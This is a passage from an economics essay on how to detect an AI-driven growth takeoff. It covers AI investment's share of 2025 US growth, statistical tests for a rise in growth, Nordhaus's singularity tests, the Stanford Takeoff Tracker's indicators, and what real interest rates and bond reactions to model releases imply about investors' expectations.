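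The economist Jason Furman attributed 92% of the growth in demand in the first half of the year to information-processing equipment and software. The bank J.P. Morgan estimated that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.1 percentage points to growth. The investment research firm Evercore ISI estimated the share of growth at 70% before subtracting imports. Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted imports and estimated the share at around 20%, and Evercore's figures are similar after the same correction.

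| Estimate | Period in 2025 | What it counts | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | first half | investment in information-processing equipment and software | 92% |
| Evercore ISI | first half | AI-driven investment, including imports | 70% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, by spending | first nine months | technology investment minus technology imports | about 20% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, by industry | first half | output of technology industries | about 40% |

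Imports make the largest difference to estimates of technology investment's contribution to growth. In the first quarter, that contribution was more than 1 percentage point before subtracting imports and almost 0.3 points after, because imports of computers grew at an annual rate of 236%. Some imported computers go to households or into warehouses, so subtracting all of them from business investment can understate its contribution. But ignoring imports is a worse error for measuring American output.

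The fourth estimate in the table is higher than the third because it measures what technology industries produce, including services from data centres built in earlier years. It also includes computing work unrelated to AI. The investment figures likewise include spending unrelated to AI, since businesses buy software and computers for many purposes and national accounts have no separate category for AI.

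Technology investment's share of growth also depends on the period measured. After subtracting imports, this investment contributed 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters. GDP growth in the same quarters was −0.6%, 3.8% and 4.3%, according to the data available at the time. The investment therefore accounted for 28% of growth in the first half but only 15% over nine months, somewhat below the "around 20%" in the paper. The first-half share was higher mostly because the economy shrank in the first quarter, rather than because of the amount of investment.

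Later revisions changed technology's share of growth again. Brown's chart shows growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025 and 4% in the second. With these rates and the same contributions, technology's share of first-half growth falls from 28% to 22%. Percentage points are a more reliable measure than shares, because a share changes when total growth is revised and becomes very large or meaningless when the rest of the economy is weak.

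None of these calculations estimates how fast the economy would have grown without AI. The builders and electricity used for data centres might otherwise have been used elsewhere, so AI's true contribution could be smaller. It could also be larger, because AI has raised share prices and made richer households wealthier. The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026), a Reuters report, says that higher-income households were driving most consumer spending after stock market gains, which came before a recent AI-led fall in share prices. Consumer spending contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025, each time more than technology investment net of imports.

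### Building AI and using it

The investment boom continued in 2026. Business spending on equipment grew at an annual rate of 21.8% in the third quarter. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics, quoted in *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), attributed the quarter's strong growth to a "rampant AI boom" and improvement elsewhere. He expected growth in 2027 to depend increasingly on capital spending, driven by AI, defence and firms rebuilding their inventories.

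Building data centres adds to growth only while the amount of building keeps rising. If the company in the earlier example buys $100 of servers every year, it adds $20 to GDP each year, but contributes to growth only in the first year. To contribute another $20 in the second year, it has to buy $200 of servers. When it stops buying, GDP falls by the amount the purchases had added. An improvement in how people work, by contrast, leaves GDP higher even after it is complete.

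A large enough building boom could push growth past Davidson's 5% threshold for a single year, even if AI had automated very little work. Technology investment is about 4% of American GDP. If imports make up half of any increase and the rest of the economy contributes 2.3 percentage points of growth, technology investment would have to rise by 135% in a year for total growth to reach 5%. It would then be about 9% of GDP, and would need to keep growing quickly to have the same effect the following year.

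Takeoff accounts such as Christiano's and Davidson's predict growth from AI doing work that people would otherwise do. Investors would probably build data centres quickly in a real takeoff, but they would also do so if they overestimated future demand.

Sales of AI services reflect the use of AI more directly than data-centre construction does. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a modern rack of AI servers costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building and power equipment. At cloud companies' list prices in October 2025, a customer would pay between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent one, while running it would cost about $0.2 million a year. A fully occupied data centre could therefore recover its cost in about a year, and its yearly revenue could add as much to GDP as the investment did.

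That calculation assumes that customers pay list prices, although large ones negotiate discounts, and that final users buy most of the services. It also doesn't show what customers do with the computing power, which may go toward building more AI, as when a developer spends investors' money on training its next model. The three largest cloud businesses took in about $350 billion in the four quarters through the third quarter of 2025, but most of that probably still came from conventional services such as web hosting and databases.

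The 2026 figures by industry are ambiguous in the same way. The industries that contributed most to growth in the second quarter were property, information, durable goods manufacturing, and finance and insurance. The information industry uses a great deal of AI, but it also includes companies that sell data processing, so its growth could come from using AI or from selling those services. Faster growth in output per hour at businesses that buy AI but don't sell it, such as insurers and law firms, would be much clearer evidence that using AI is raising output.

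## Separating an AI signal from normal variation in growth

US real GDP shrank 0.1% in 1991 and grew 4.0% in 1994, according to *Real Gross Domestic Product*, a series from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Swings of this size happen without AI, so a small AI effect could go unnoticed for decades, while a large one would be clear within a year or two.

### How long a rise takes to detect

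One way to look for a rise in growth is to compare the average since some date with the average over an earlier period, such as the previous 30 years. Both averages are uncertain, because a few good or bad years can move them. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of *s* percentage points and each year is independent of the others, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

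*s* × √(1/30 + 1/*n*),

where *n* is the number of recent years. By the usual convention, a rise is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large at most 5% of the time. It then has to be at least 1.645 standard errors. If growth has risen by *d* points for good, the expected difference reaches this threshold after

*n* = 1 ÷ ((*d* ÷ 1.645*s*)² − 1/30) years.

*Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?*, by the economists James Stock and Mark Watson, puts the standard deviation of annual American growth at 2.7 percentage points from 1960 to 1983 and 1.6 from 1984 to 2001. The table uses both figures. Its last column shows how long it would take to have an 80% chance of a significant result, calculated by replacing 1.645 with 2.486 in the formula.

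| Lasting rise in growth | Years until significant on average, *s* = 2.7 | Years until significant on average, *s* = 1.6 | Years for an 80% chance, *s* = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | never | 363 | never |
| 1 point | 57.6 | 9.0 | 33.5 |
| 2 points | 5.9 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| 3 points | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

In the calmer period, a 3-point rise in growth would usually show within one year. After about nine years, a 1-point rise would be statistically significant only half the time, because random variation makes the measured rise too low as often as too high.

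A rise of half a point is practically undetectable. The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 30 earlier years, and no number of later years can make up for that. A rise of less than 0.48 points (1.645 × 1.6 ÷ √30) would, on average, never reach the threshold. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a point to growth by 2030. GDP figures alone could not distinguish that scenario from one in which AI adds nothing. The paper's extreme scenario, with growth of 15% a year, would be obvious at once.

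These figures are for the United States. World growth is probably steadier because booms in some countries offset slumps in others, so the same rise in growth should be somewhat easier to detect in world output.

### Why the real wait is longer

The formula assumes that each year's growth is independent of the last, but booms and slumps often last for several years. Because of this autocorrelation, ten years of data contain less information than ten independent years would. Suppose the correlation between one year and the next is 0.3 and fades geometrically after that. With *s* at 1.6, the average wait for a 1-point rise to become significant increases from nine years to about 21. A 3-point rise would still become significant within a year.

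Growth is autocorrelated from quarter to quarter. The St. Louis Fed's *International Economic Trends* (2005) gives the standard deviation of quarterly American growth after 1984 as 2.1 points. If quarters were independent, the standard deviation over four of them would be half that, or 1.05 points, but Stock and Watson's figure is 1.6. A strong quarter is therefore often followed by another, and two in a row are less unusual than they look. Growth of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 was less than one quarterly standard deviation above a normal rate of, say, 2.5%.

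Data revisions add another kind of error. BEA raised its estimate for that quarter by 0.9 points, almost half a standard deviation, within about a month. Errors that affect one quarter or year at random matter little over a decade because they mostly cancel out, but a mistake in the price index for software could distort every recent year in the same direction. If such shared errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the time needed to detect a 1-point rise increases from nine years to 13, even without autocorrelation.

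The calculation also assumes that the economist knows when the rise began and tests for it only once. Someone who tests each new year separately has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. Trying many possible start dates and choosing the one that gives the strongest result also makes a false alarm more likely.

A significant result also doesn't identify the cause. With *s* at 1.6, a single year passes the test if growth is about 2.7 points above the baseline. American output grew by 6.2% in 2021, according to FRED, which is enough to pass, but it grew that fast because the economy was recovering from the pandemic.

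Growth was 2.5% in 2022, 2.9% in 2023, 2.8% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, an average of about 2.6%. A four-year average has to be 1.4 points above the baseline to be significant, so if normal growth is 2.5%, these years show no sign of a rise. They make a lasting rise of 3 points very unlikely, but are much weaker evidence against a rise of 1 point, which other things, such as slower growth in the workforce, could have offset.

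### From invisible to unmistakable

So far the rise has been constant, but AI's contribution to growth would increase every year if AI output were multiplying. Suppose AI output starts at 0.1% of the economy and everything else stays constant, as in the simplest version of Christiano's two-part model. The table shows how many percentage points AI adds to growth each year.

| Year | AI output doubles every year | AI output triples every year |
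|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 15.0 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 39.1 |

If AI output triples every year, its contribution to growth first becomes statistically significant in the fourth year. Two years earlier, the contribution is 0.6 percentage points, and one that stayed at that level would take generations to detect. If AI output doubles every year, the contribution rises from 0.4 points to 3.1 in three years. Economists might therefore not detect AI in the growth figures until a year or two before its effect is obvious to everyone.

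The starting share may already be higher. In a preliminary estimate reported in Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026), Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey put American "AI GDP" at about $250 billion in 2025, or roughly 0.8% of the economy. Their total covers both the use of AI models and their development. In *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), they also find that spending on computing power for AI grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, and computing capacity by over 200%.

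If AI GDP also grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, it would add 1.1 percentage points to American growth in 2026, 2.7 in 2027 and 6.2 in 2028. The economy grew about 2.3% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, with no sign of an extra point, but normal variation could easily hide one. The 6.2 points in 2028 would be hard to mistake for normal variation.

Both calculations treat AI output as an addition to everything else. If AI replaces people who then can't find other work, or if data centres use builders and electricity that other industries need, total output rises by less. Both also assume that AI keeps growing at the same pace as its share of the economy rises from under 1% to more than 10%. Shortages of chips, electricity or customers could slow that growth at any point. Normal growth figures are therefore just as compatible with no takeoff as with an imminent one.

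Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the total amount of AI work, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year, with better algorithms as the largest cause. Spending on computing power grew by a factor of only about 2.4, so most of the increase came from each dollar buying roughly nine times as much. AI's share of spending, which determines how soon AI can dominate total growth, did not necessarily grow twentyfold. They also argue that national accounts were not designed to track this activity and that statistical agencies should start separate accounts for AI.

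### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Since growth alone is a late signal, economists have looked for other changes that ought to accompany it. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a working paper that he published in a journal in 2021, derives several from a standard model of growth. Output in the model comes from labour and "information capital", meaning computers and software that keep getting better:

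growth of output = *a* × (growth of capital + improvement of capital) + (1 − *a*) × growth of labour

Here *a* is the capital share, assuming competitive markets. If capital grows by 5% a year and improves by 10% a year while labour stays constant, output grows by 6% a year when *a* is 0.4 and by 12% when *a* is 0.8. Faster growth also allows more investment in machines, which raises growth further.

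Whether *a* rises depends on the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour. If the elasticity is above 1, businesses switch so heavily to the improving machines that the capital share approaches 100% and growth increases without limit. If it is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and the capital share shrinks towards zero. Output per person then stops growing in the model, however good computers become. If it is exactly 1, the capital share and long-run growth both stay constant.

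Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1.25, a constant workforce, and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth looks unremarkable for a long time, then goes "off the charts" after about 70 years, even though capital is still improving at the same rate. Wages are growing by 200% a year by year 80, even as workers' share of income approaches zero.

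He turned this reasoning into six tests and applied them to American data. The last column of the table shows which ones the Takeoff Tracker later adopted.

| Expected before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | His verdict | In the Takeoff Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Estimates close to 1, too imprecise to tell | ambiguous | no |
| Accelerating productivity | Total factor productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | negative | yes |
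| Rising capital share | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | positive | yes |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio of capital to output falling slowly since 1960 | negative | no |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | positive | yes |
| Productivity gains that official statistics miss | No surge in industries that use information technology | negative | no |

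Nordhaus's sixth test examines technologists' argument that productivity was already booming and statisticians were failing to measure it. He reasoned that if computers and software were improving much faster than official figures showed, the industries that use them would seem to become more productive for no visible reason. He found no broad sign of this up to 2014.

Nordhaus also tested whether consumers shift their spending towards goods that become cheaper, which would speed up growth from the demand side. Data on 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929 show a slight shift away from these goods, which slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

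Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year, the rate at which Davidson's impact takeoff ends. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when the capital share passes 80%. He extended the recent trend in the capital share in a straight line and found it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of all capital. He concluded that the singularity was "not near".

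*Failed Singularity Model*, an Overcoming Bias commentary on the working paper, counts four of the six predictions as rejected. This slightly overstates the results in the 2017 version, where one of those four is ambiguous.

More recent data would hardly change Nordhaus's date. Workers received 53.0% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, which leaves 47% for capital and other incomes. If that 47% share rose at his rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% in about 2096.

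The extrapolation is the weakest part of Nordhaus's argument, however. In the model, the capital share rises because machines keep improving, and a sudden improvement could make it rise much faster. An AI sector that tripled every year could go from 0.1% of the economy to 8% in four years, and a linear extrapolation from the preceding decades would not predict it. The six tests are good evidence that no singularity was under way when he ran them, but much weaker evidence of how far off one was.

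### Why the capital share matters, and when it misleads

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain why growth and the capital share should usually rise together. If machines can do all work, an economy can expand simply by having machines build more machines. More of its income then goes to their owners. Land and other natural resources could still limit growth, but if these account for only 5% of income, automation raises the capital share from 33% to 95%. Long-run growth in this model equals

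growth of technology ÷ (1 − capital share).

If technology improves by 1% a year, growth goes from 1.5% to 20%.

Trammell and Korinek also describe an exception in which machines can build machines without any help, but consumer goods and services still need workers, with an elasticity of exactly 1. If workers receive two-thirds of spending on consumption and the stock of machines grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by about 10% a year while the workers' share stays the same. Someone who watched only the capital share of the consumer industries would miss the takeoff. Trammell and Korinek regard this as a special case because it requires an elasticity of exactly 1.

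The opposite error, mistaking an unrelated rise in the capital share for a sign of automation, is more likely in practice. Nordhaus noted that some economists attributed much of the increase in the capital share to housing or to measurement problems. His own figure for capital income includes depreciation and the earnings of the self-employed, so he thought it probably overstated the change.

### The Takeoff Tracker's twelve indicators

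The Takeoff Tracker updates this approach. By July 2026 the lab had renamed it the Transformation Tracker and defined its target as a transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dropped three of Nordhaus's tests. Timely estimates of the elasticity are hard to produce and interpret. Gains missing from official statistics by definition don't appear in any regular series, though the lab plans to add an indicator based on GDP-B. The ratio of capital to output could rise or fall, since companies may first build a lot of equipment that adds little to output and later get far more output from each unit of it.

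The new indicators include output growth, energy use and real interest rates. The lab expects real interest rates to rise if people foresee explosive growth, whereas Nordhaus's working paper had them falling to zero. The table shows the gradings in June and July.

| Indicator | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | neutral | neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | neutral | neutral |
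| Labour productivity growth | neutral | neutral |
| Real interest rate on ten-year US government bonds | neutral | mild |
| Capital share | strong | strong |
| Capital share along the supply chain, electronics | neutral | neutral |
| Capital share along the supply chain, highest industry | neutral | neutral |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | mild | mild |
| Software as a share of software and R&D assets | mild | mild |
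| Software and R&D as a share of business assets | strong | strong |
| Growth of primary energy consumption | neutral | neutral |
| Growth of electricity generation | mild | mild |

The two supply-chain indicators measure the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital across all stages of production. For example, the maker of a $100 robot might pay $30 in wages, keep $30 as a return on its equipment and buy $40 of parts. If the parts supplier pays $10 in wages and keeps the other $30, capital receives $60 of the $100. A share of 100% would mean that machines were making machines with no paid labour anywhere in the chain.

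This tests Trammell and Korinek's mechanism more directly than the capital share of the whole economy does, and it would also detect their exception. The result so far is negative. The highest figure for any industry is flat and below its level earlier in the century, and the figure for electronics is flat or falling slightly. The economy-wide capital share is therefore rising without any sign that electronics production needs less labour than before, which makes AI a less likely explanation for the rise.

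The lab tracks energy use because it expects an explosive expansion of machinery to require a lot of energy, even if the machines become more efficient. Nordhaus was less sure that energy use had to rise with output. He calculated that the power needed for a given rate of computation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the first electronic computers. So far, growth in total energy consumption is close to its historical average, and growth in electricity generation is slightly above average. New data centres use electricity whether or not anyone does useful work with them, so electricity generation is a better measure of how much AI companies are building than of what AI contributes.

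### How the tracker grades an indicator

The lab compares the latest year of each indicator with values simulated from the indicator's pre-2020 trend, which it holds flat at the 2010 level. It first converts each share *p* into ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit, so that it can treat shares and growth rates alike. The trend is a straight line, usually starting in 1997. The model also estimates how long departures from the trend tend to last, to account for autocorrelation.

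To account for uncertainty about the trend, the lab generates many artificial histories from the fitted model, refits the model to each one, and runs its simulations from the refitted versions. It grades results in the top 20% of the simulated range as mild evidence, those in the top 5% as strong evidence, and those in the bottom 20% as contradictory evidence.

The test uses the level in 2010 on a straight line fitted to the years 1997 to 2019. That level is close to the average of the whole period, because the line passes through the average at about the midpoint, 2008. The test is therefore roughly whether the latest year is unusually high compared with the two decades before the pandemic.

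The tracker grades growth rates much like the one-year test above. If output growth has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, growth has to be about 1.3 points above the baseline to count as mild evidence and 2.6 points above to count as strong evidence. A lasting rise of 1 point would produce a strong grade in about 15% of years and at least a mild grade in about 41%. Because each grade uses only the latest year, the evidence would look no stronger after twenty years than after two. The tracker is therefore better at detecting a large acceleration quickly than at confirming a small one.

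### How much of the reading could be chance

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's June research note, *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), grades seven indicators as neutral, three as mild evidence and two as strong evidence, as of May 2026. It finds no "decisive evidence of takeoff" overall. In the July update, the lab changed its grade for real interest rates from neutral to mild, bringing the totals to six neutral, four mild and two strong. Its comment on interest rates did not change, so the indicator probably only just crossed the cut-off.

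Some favourable grades would appear even if nothing had changed. Each of the twelve indicators would have a 20% chance of landing in the top fifth of its range, so on average about 2.4 would be graded mild or strong. If the indicators were independent, the chance of five or more such grades would be about 7%, and the chance of six or more about 2%. On that assumption, the July reading would be quite unusual.

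But the indicators are far from independent. Two of them include the same stock of software, both measures of productivity growth depend directly on output growth, and electricity is a large part of energy use. Related indicators tend to be high at the same time, so these percentages understate the chance of getting five or six favourable results at once.

The flat baseline matters even more. Imagine a capital share that was 40% in 2010, has risen by 0.4 points a year since long before then, and normally fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Measured against its 2010 level, it enters the top 5% of normal variation when it passes 42.5% in 2016, more than six years before ChatGPT. By 2026 the share is 46.4%, and the tracker would grade it as strong evidence by a wide margin, even though the share has only followed its old trend.

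The tracker's two strong grades went to the capital share and the share of software and R&D in business assets, both of which are continuing old upward trends. Of the ten remaining indicators, three were favourable in June and four in July, compared with the two that chance alone would give on average. Again assuming independence, the probability of getting at least three by chance is 32%, and of getting at least four, 12%.

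The flat baseline sometimes makes takeoff harder to show. It is a stricter test than the old trend for a series that was falling before 2020, because the series has to climb back to a higher level before it counts as evidence. Information equipment's share of all business equipment fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since returned to its level of the early 2000s. This change of direction arguably deserves more weight than either of the two results graded strong.

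The lab can reasonably reply that a takeoff might begin as the continuation of an old trend. In Nordhaus's simulation, the capital share drifts upwards for decades before growth explodes, so a test only for breaks in the trend would detect nothing until late. But the same drift would also continue if housing costs or workers' weak bargaining power were causing it. If a strong grade is almost certain whether or not a takeoff is coming, it hardly changes the odds of one. The grade also can't show when a takeoff began, because the trend was already there before 2010.

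Which indicators were favourable matters more than how many were. In July, all the favourable indicators except the capital share and interest rates measured company purchases or electricity generation. Output and productivity, which measure what the economy gets in return, were neutral. An investment boom alone could produce this pattern.

Other observers read the national figures similarly. The Federal Reserve (2026), in a July note, finds "limited signs of broad-based transformation" in data on output and the labour market, with the real effects of AI concentrated in certain parts of the economy. Philip Trammell, who works on the tracker, writes on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page that there is still little evidence of a rapid wave of automation. In mid-November 2026, the overview page of the lab's *AI Economic Indicators* still reported no decisive evidence. The lab has promised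 a working paper with more detail on its method. The paper could make the gradings easier to interpret by also comparing each indicator with its trend projected forward from 2019.

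## What interest rates and share prices imply

Investors have reason to act on a takeoff before it happens. The price of a thirty-year bond today depends on what people expect over the next thirty years. If enough investors expected explosive growth, interest rates and share prices should move well before output does. Market prices are also available every day and, unlike output figures, aren't revised later.

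### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue for watching real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. An extra $1,000 is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so people who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save for then, and some will want to borrow against their future income. With fewer lenders and more borrowers, the real interest rate rises until lending matches borrowing. It also rises if people expect AI to kill everyone, because they have little reason to save for years they don't expect to live through.

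Economists summarise the first part of this in the Ramsey rule:

*r* = ρ + γ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, and ρ is impatience, the return people want for waiting even if they won't be any richer. The last symbol, γ, measures how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when γ is 1 and a quarter as much when γ is 2. Extinction risk works like extra impatience, so a yearly probability δ that everyone dies gives roughly

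*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*.

The table compares expected growth of 2% and 10% with ρ at 1%.

| | Growth of 2% | Growth of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, no extinction risk | 3% | 11% |
| γ = 1, extinction risk of 1% a year | 4% | 12% |
| γ = 2, no extinction risk | 5% | 21% |

Chow and colleagues define a good transformative outcome as growth above 30% a year. If γ is 1, growth of 30% implies a real interest rate of about 31%.

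In these examples people are certain about growth. Suppose instead that investors see only some chance that growth will jump from 2% to 10% in ten years and stay there. A bond that makes a single payment in thirty years is worth far more to them if the jump doesn't happen, so that case dominates its price. With γ and ρ as in the first row, its yield (the yearly return to someone who holds it to the end) would be:

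| Chance of the jump | Thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 7.2% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A small probability of a takeoff can raise long-term yields only slightly. If investors saw a 10% chance that money would be worthless in thirty years, whether through extinction or limitless abundance, the thirty-year yield would rise by only −ln(0.9) ÷ 30, or 0.35 percentage points. Low real rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of a takeoff, but not that they rule one out.

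But uncertainty about growth lowers interest rates, because people save more when they can't tell how well off they will be. In the standard version of the model, it lowers the rate by ½γ² times the variance of growth. If γ is 2 and the standard deviation of growth is 10 percentage points, the rate falls by 2 percentage points.

Chow and colleagues discuss two further cases in which faster growth would not change interest rates. In one, people care only about how much they consume relative to everyone else. In the other, new goods keep appearing, so extra money stays valuable however rich people are. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues' two exceptions do not apply to the prospect of extinction, which should still raise rates.

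### Do growth expectations move rates in practice?

Chow and colleagues tested the relation by comparing real interest rates with ten-year forecasts from surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. They measured real rates with inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, where they could. Elsewhere they subtracted forecasters' expected inflation from ordinary bond yields. They also tried to remove the part of each yield that compensates for the risk of default.

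Countries and years with higher expected growth had higher real interest rates. Each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate 0.60 to 0.65 points higher when measured with inflation-linked bonds, and 0.19 points higher with the second measure. Chow and colleagues put more trust in comparisons of changes over time, where the estimates averaged 0.53 points. Based on that average, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% would add about 4 points to real rates, about half of what the Ramsey rule gives with γ = 1.

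That extrapolates far beyond the data, though. To limit noise, Chow and colleagues dropped cases where expected GDP growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, so they measured the response to small changes. Expected growth explained at most 27% of the variation in real rates and at most 10% of the variation in changes in those rates. A test of causation using patent announcements was still unfinished in the 2023 version of the paper.

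The evidence on extinction is more indirect, because nobody has observed how a bond market responds when investors expect it. Chow and colleagues cite research on individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't establish any particular effect on interest rates.

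### Real yields in 2026

In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that the low real rates of early 2023 could mean either that transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that investors were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) took low rates as evidence for long timelines, citing a one-year real rate of 1.2% and a thirty-year rate of 1.6% in May 2023. The one-year rate is weak evidence about AI timelines because it mostly reflects central bank policy and the business cycle.

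The thirty-year rate has since doubled. Inflation-protected US government bonds (TIPS) yielded 3.19% at thirty years and 2.78% at ten years on 23 November 2026, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026) gives a long-run mean of 1.14% for the thirty-year rate and a low of −0.44% in November 2021. The Takeoff Tracker reclassified the ten-year rate from neutral to mild evidence in July, and yields have risen since.

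If expected growth alone had caused the increase since May 2023, investors would now expect growth to be about 1.6 percentage points a year higher with γ at 1, or 3 points higher at the slope Chow and colleagues measured. But there are more ordinary explanations. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026), on an auction in August, attributes the high yield to heavy borrowing by the government and companies and to inflation caused by the war in Iran. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports inflation of 3.8% in October and an expected Federal Reserve rate rise in December. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that ten-year real yields rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November. That is about as much as a 10% chance of takeoff adds in the example above.

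Corporate borrowing complicates this, since some of it pays for data centres. To that extent, AI is raising real rates because companies are borrowing to build it, not because households expect to be rich.

Comparing yields at different maturities helps a little. A ten-year yield of 2.78% and a thirty-year yield of 3.19% together imply a real rate of about 3.4% for the twenty years from 2036. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, that corresponds to growth of 2.4% per person, or less if part of the yield compensates investors for tying up money for so long. Investors who were sure of 10% growth in those years would want a real rate of 11%. Real yields are high by recent standards, though the ten-year yield reached 4.41% in January 2000, and they are far below what this model would predict if investors were confident of a takeoff.

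### How bonds reacted to new AI models

Interest rates have too many causes for their level alone to show the effect of AI, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how US government bond yields moved around major model releases. It covers 30 release dates for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The paper tracks yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after, and repeats the analysis with 15 days on either side.

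Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The decline affected both ordinary bonds and TIPS, mainly those with longer maturities. An earlier version by Andrews and Farboodi, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, also found that yields fell.

Andrews and Farboodi checked for coincidence by drawing 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that the probability of a result this extreme was 3.9% with the 15-day window and 13.2% with the 30-day one. They then split the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later. For the 17 releases where it moved earlier, the probabilities were 0.7% and 4.0%. They found no significant change around the other 13.

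The pattern also held with controls for economic surprises and market volatility, and dropping any single release changed it little. But the sample has only 30 release dates, 16 of them in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. Removing some pairs or trios of releases makes the result statistically insignificant. Yields also began to fall 10 to 15 days before the release. Early access for outside testers could explain this, but so could unrelated news.

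It is puzzling that yields fell. If investors believed in a takeoff and reasoned as Chow and colleagues suppose, good news about AI should have pushed yields up. In a simple model with γ at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or the end of scarcity) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that comes to about 1.5 or 2.9 points, respectively. They regard these totals as surprisingly large and the model as unrealistic. It is hard to see why faster AI progress than expected would have led investors to cut their growth forecasts so much.

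### Who gains from AI

Other explanations do not assume that everyone shares in growth. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, describes a model in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero (Marginal Revolution, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI may shift wealth towards owners of risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds gain nothing or lose.

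In a hypothetical economy, workers consume 60 and owners consume 40. Ten years later, workers consume 40 and owners consume 160. Total consumption has doubled, but workers' consumption has fallen by about 4% a year. If workers are the ones who buy safe bonds, the Ramsey rule with ρ at 1% and γ at 1 gives a real interest rate of −3%, because workers save when they expect to become poorer.

Another explanation is that AI makes wealthy households wealthier, they save a larger share of what they have, and the extra saving pushes rates down. Unlike Maresca's account, this one is compatible with most people becoming better off. Faster growth could also lower rates by making US government debt safer, but the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

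None of these explains why yields fell after good news without rising after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't very bad. On a separate Metaculus question, about human-level AI before 2040, the average probability rose by 0.5 points even around the 13 disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others.

Theory also leaves open whether belief in AI raises or lowers interest rates. An earlier model, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), assumes that a household's share of AI labour will depend on its wealth when transformative AI arrives. Households in the model therefore compete to accumulate wealth, which raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%. If belief in AI can move rates in either direction, we can't tell from their level when that belief took hold unless we also know who investors think will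 benefit.

### Share prices

Chow and colleagues consider AI companies' share prices harder to interpret than interest rates, although high share prices look like a more direct sign. Shares are worthless if AI kills everyone. A government might seize the profits of a company that built transformative AI, and the company that builds it may not be publicly traded.

Faster growth can even lower share prices, because higher interest rates make future profits worth less today. If dividends grow forever at the same rate as consumption, a share is worth

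dividend ÷ (*r* − *g*) = dividend ÷ (ρ + (γ − 1)*g*).

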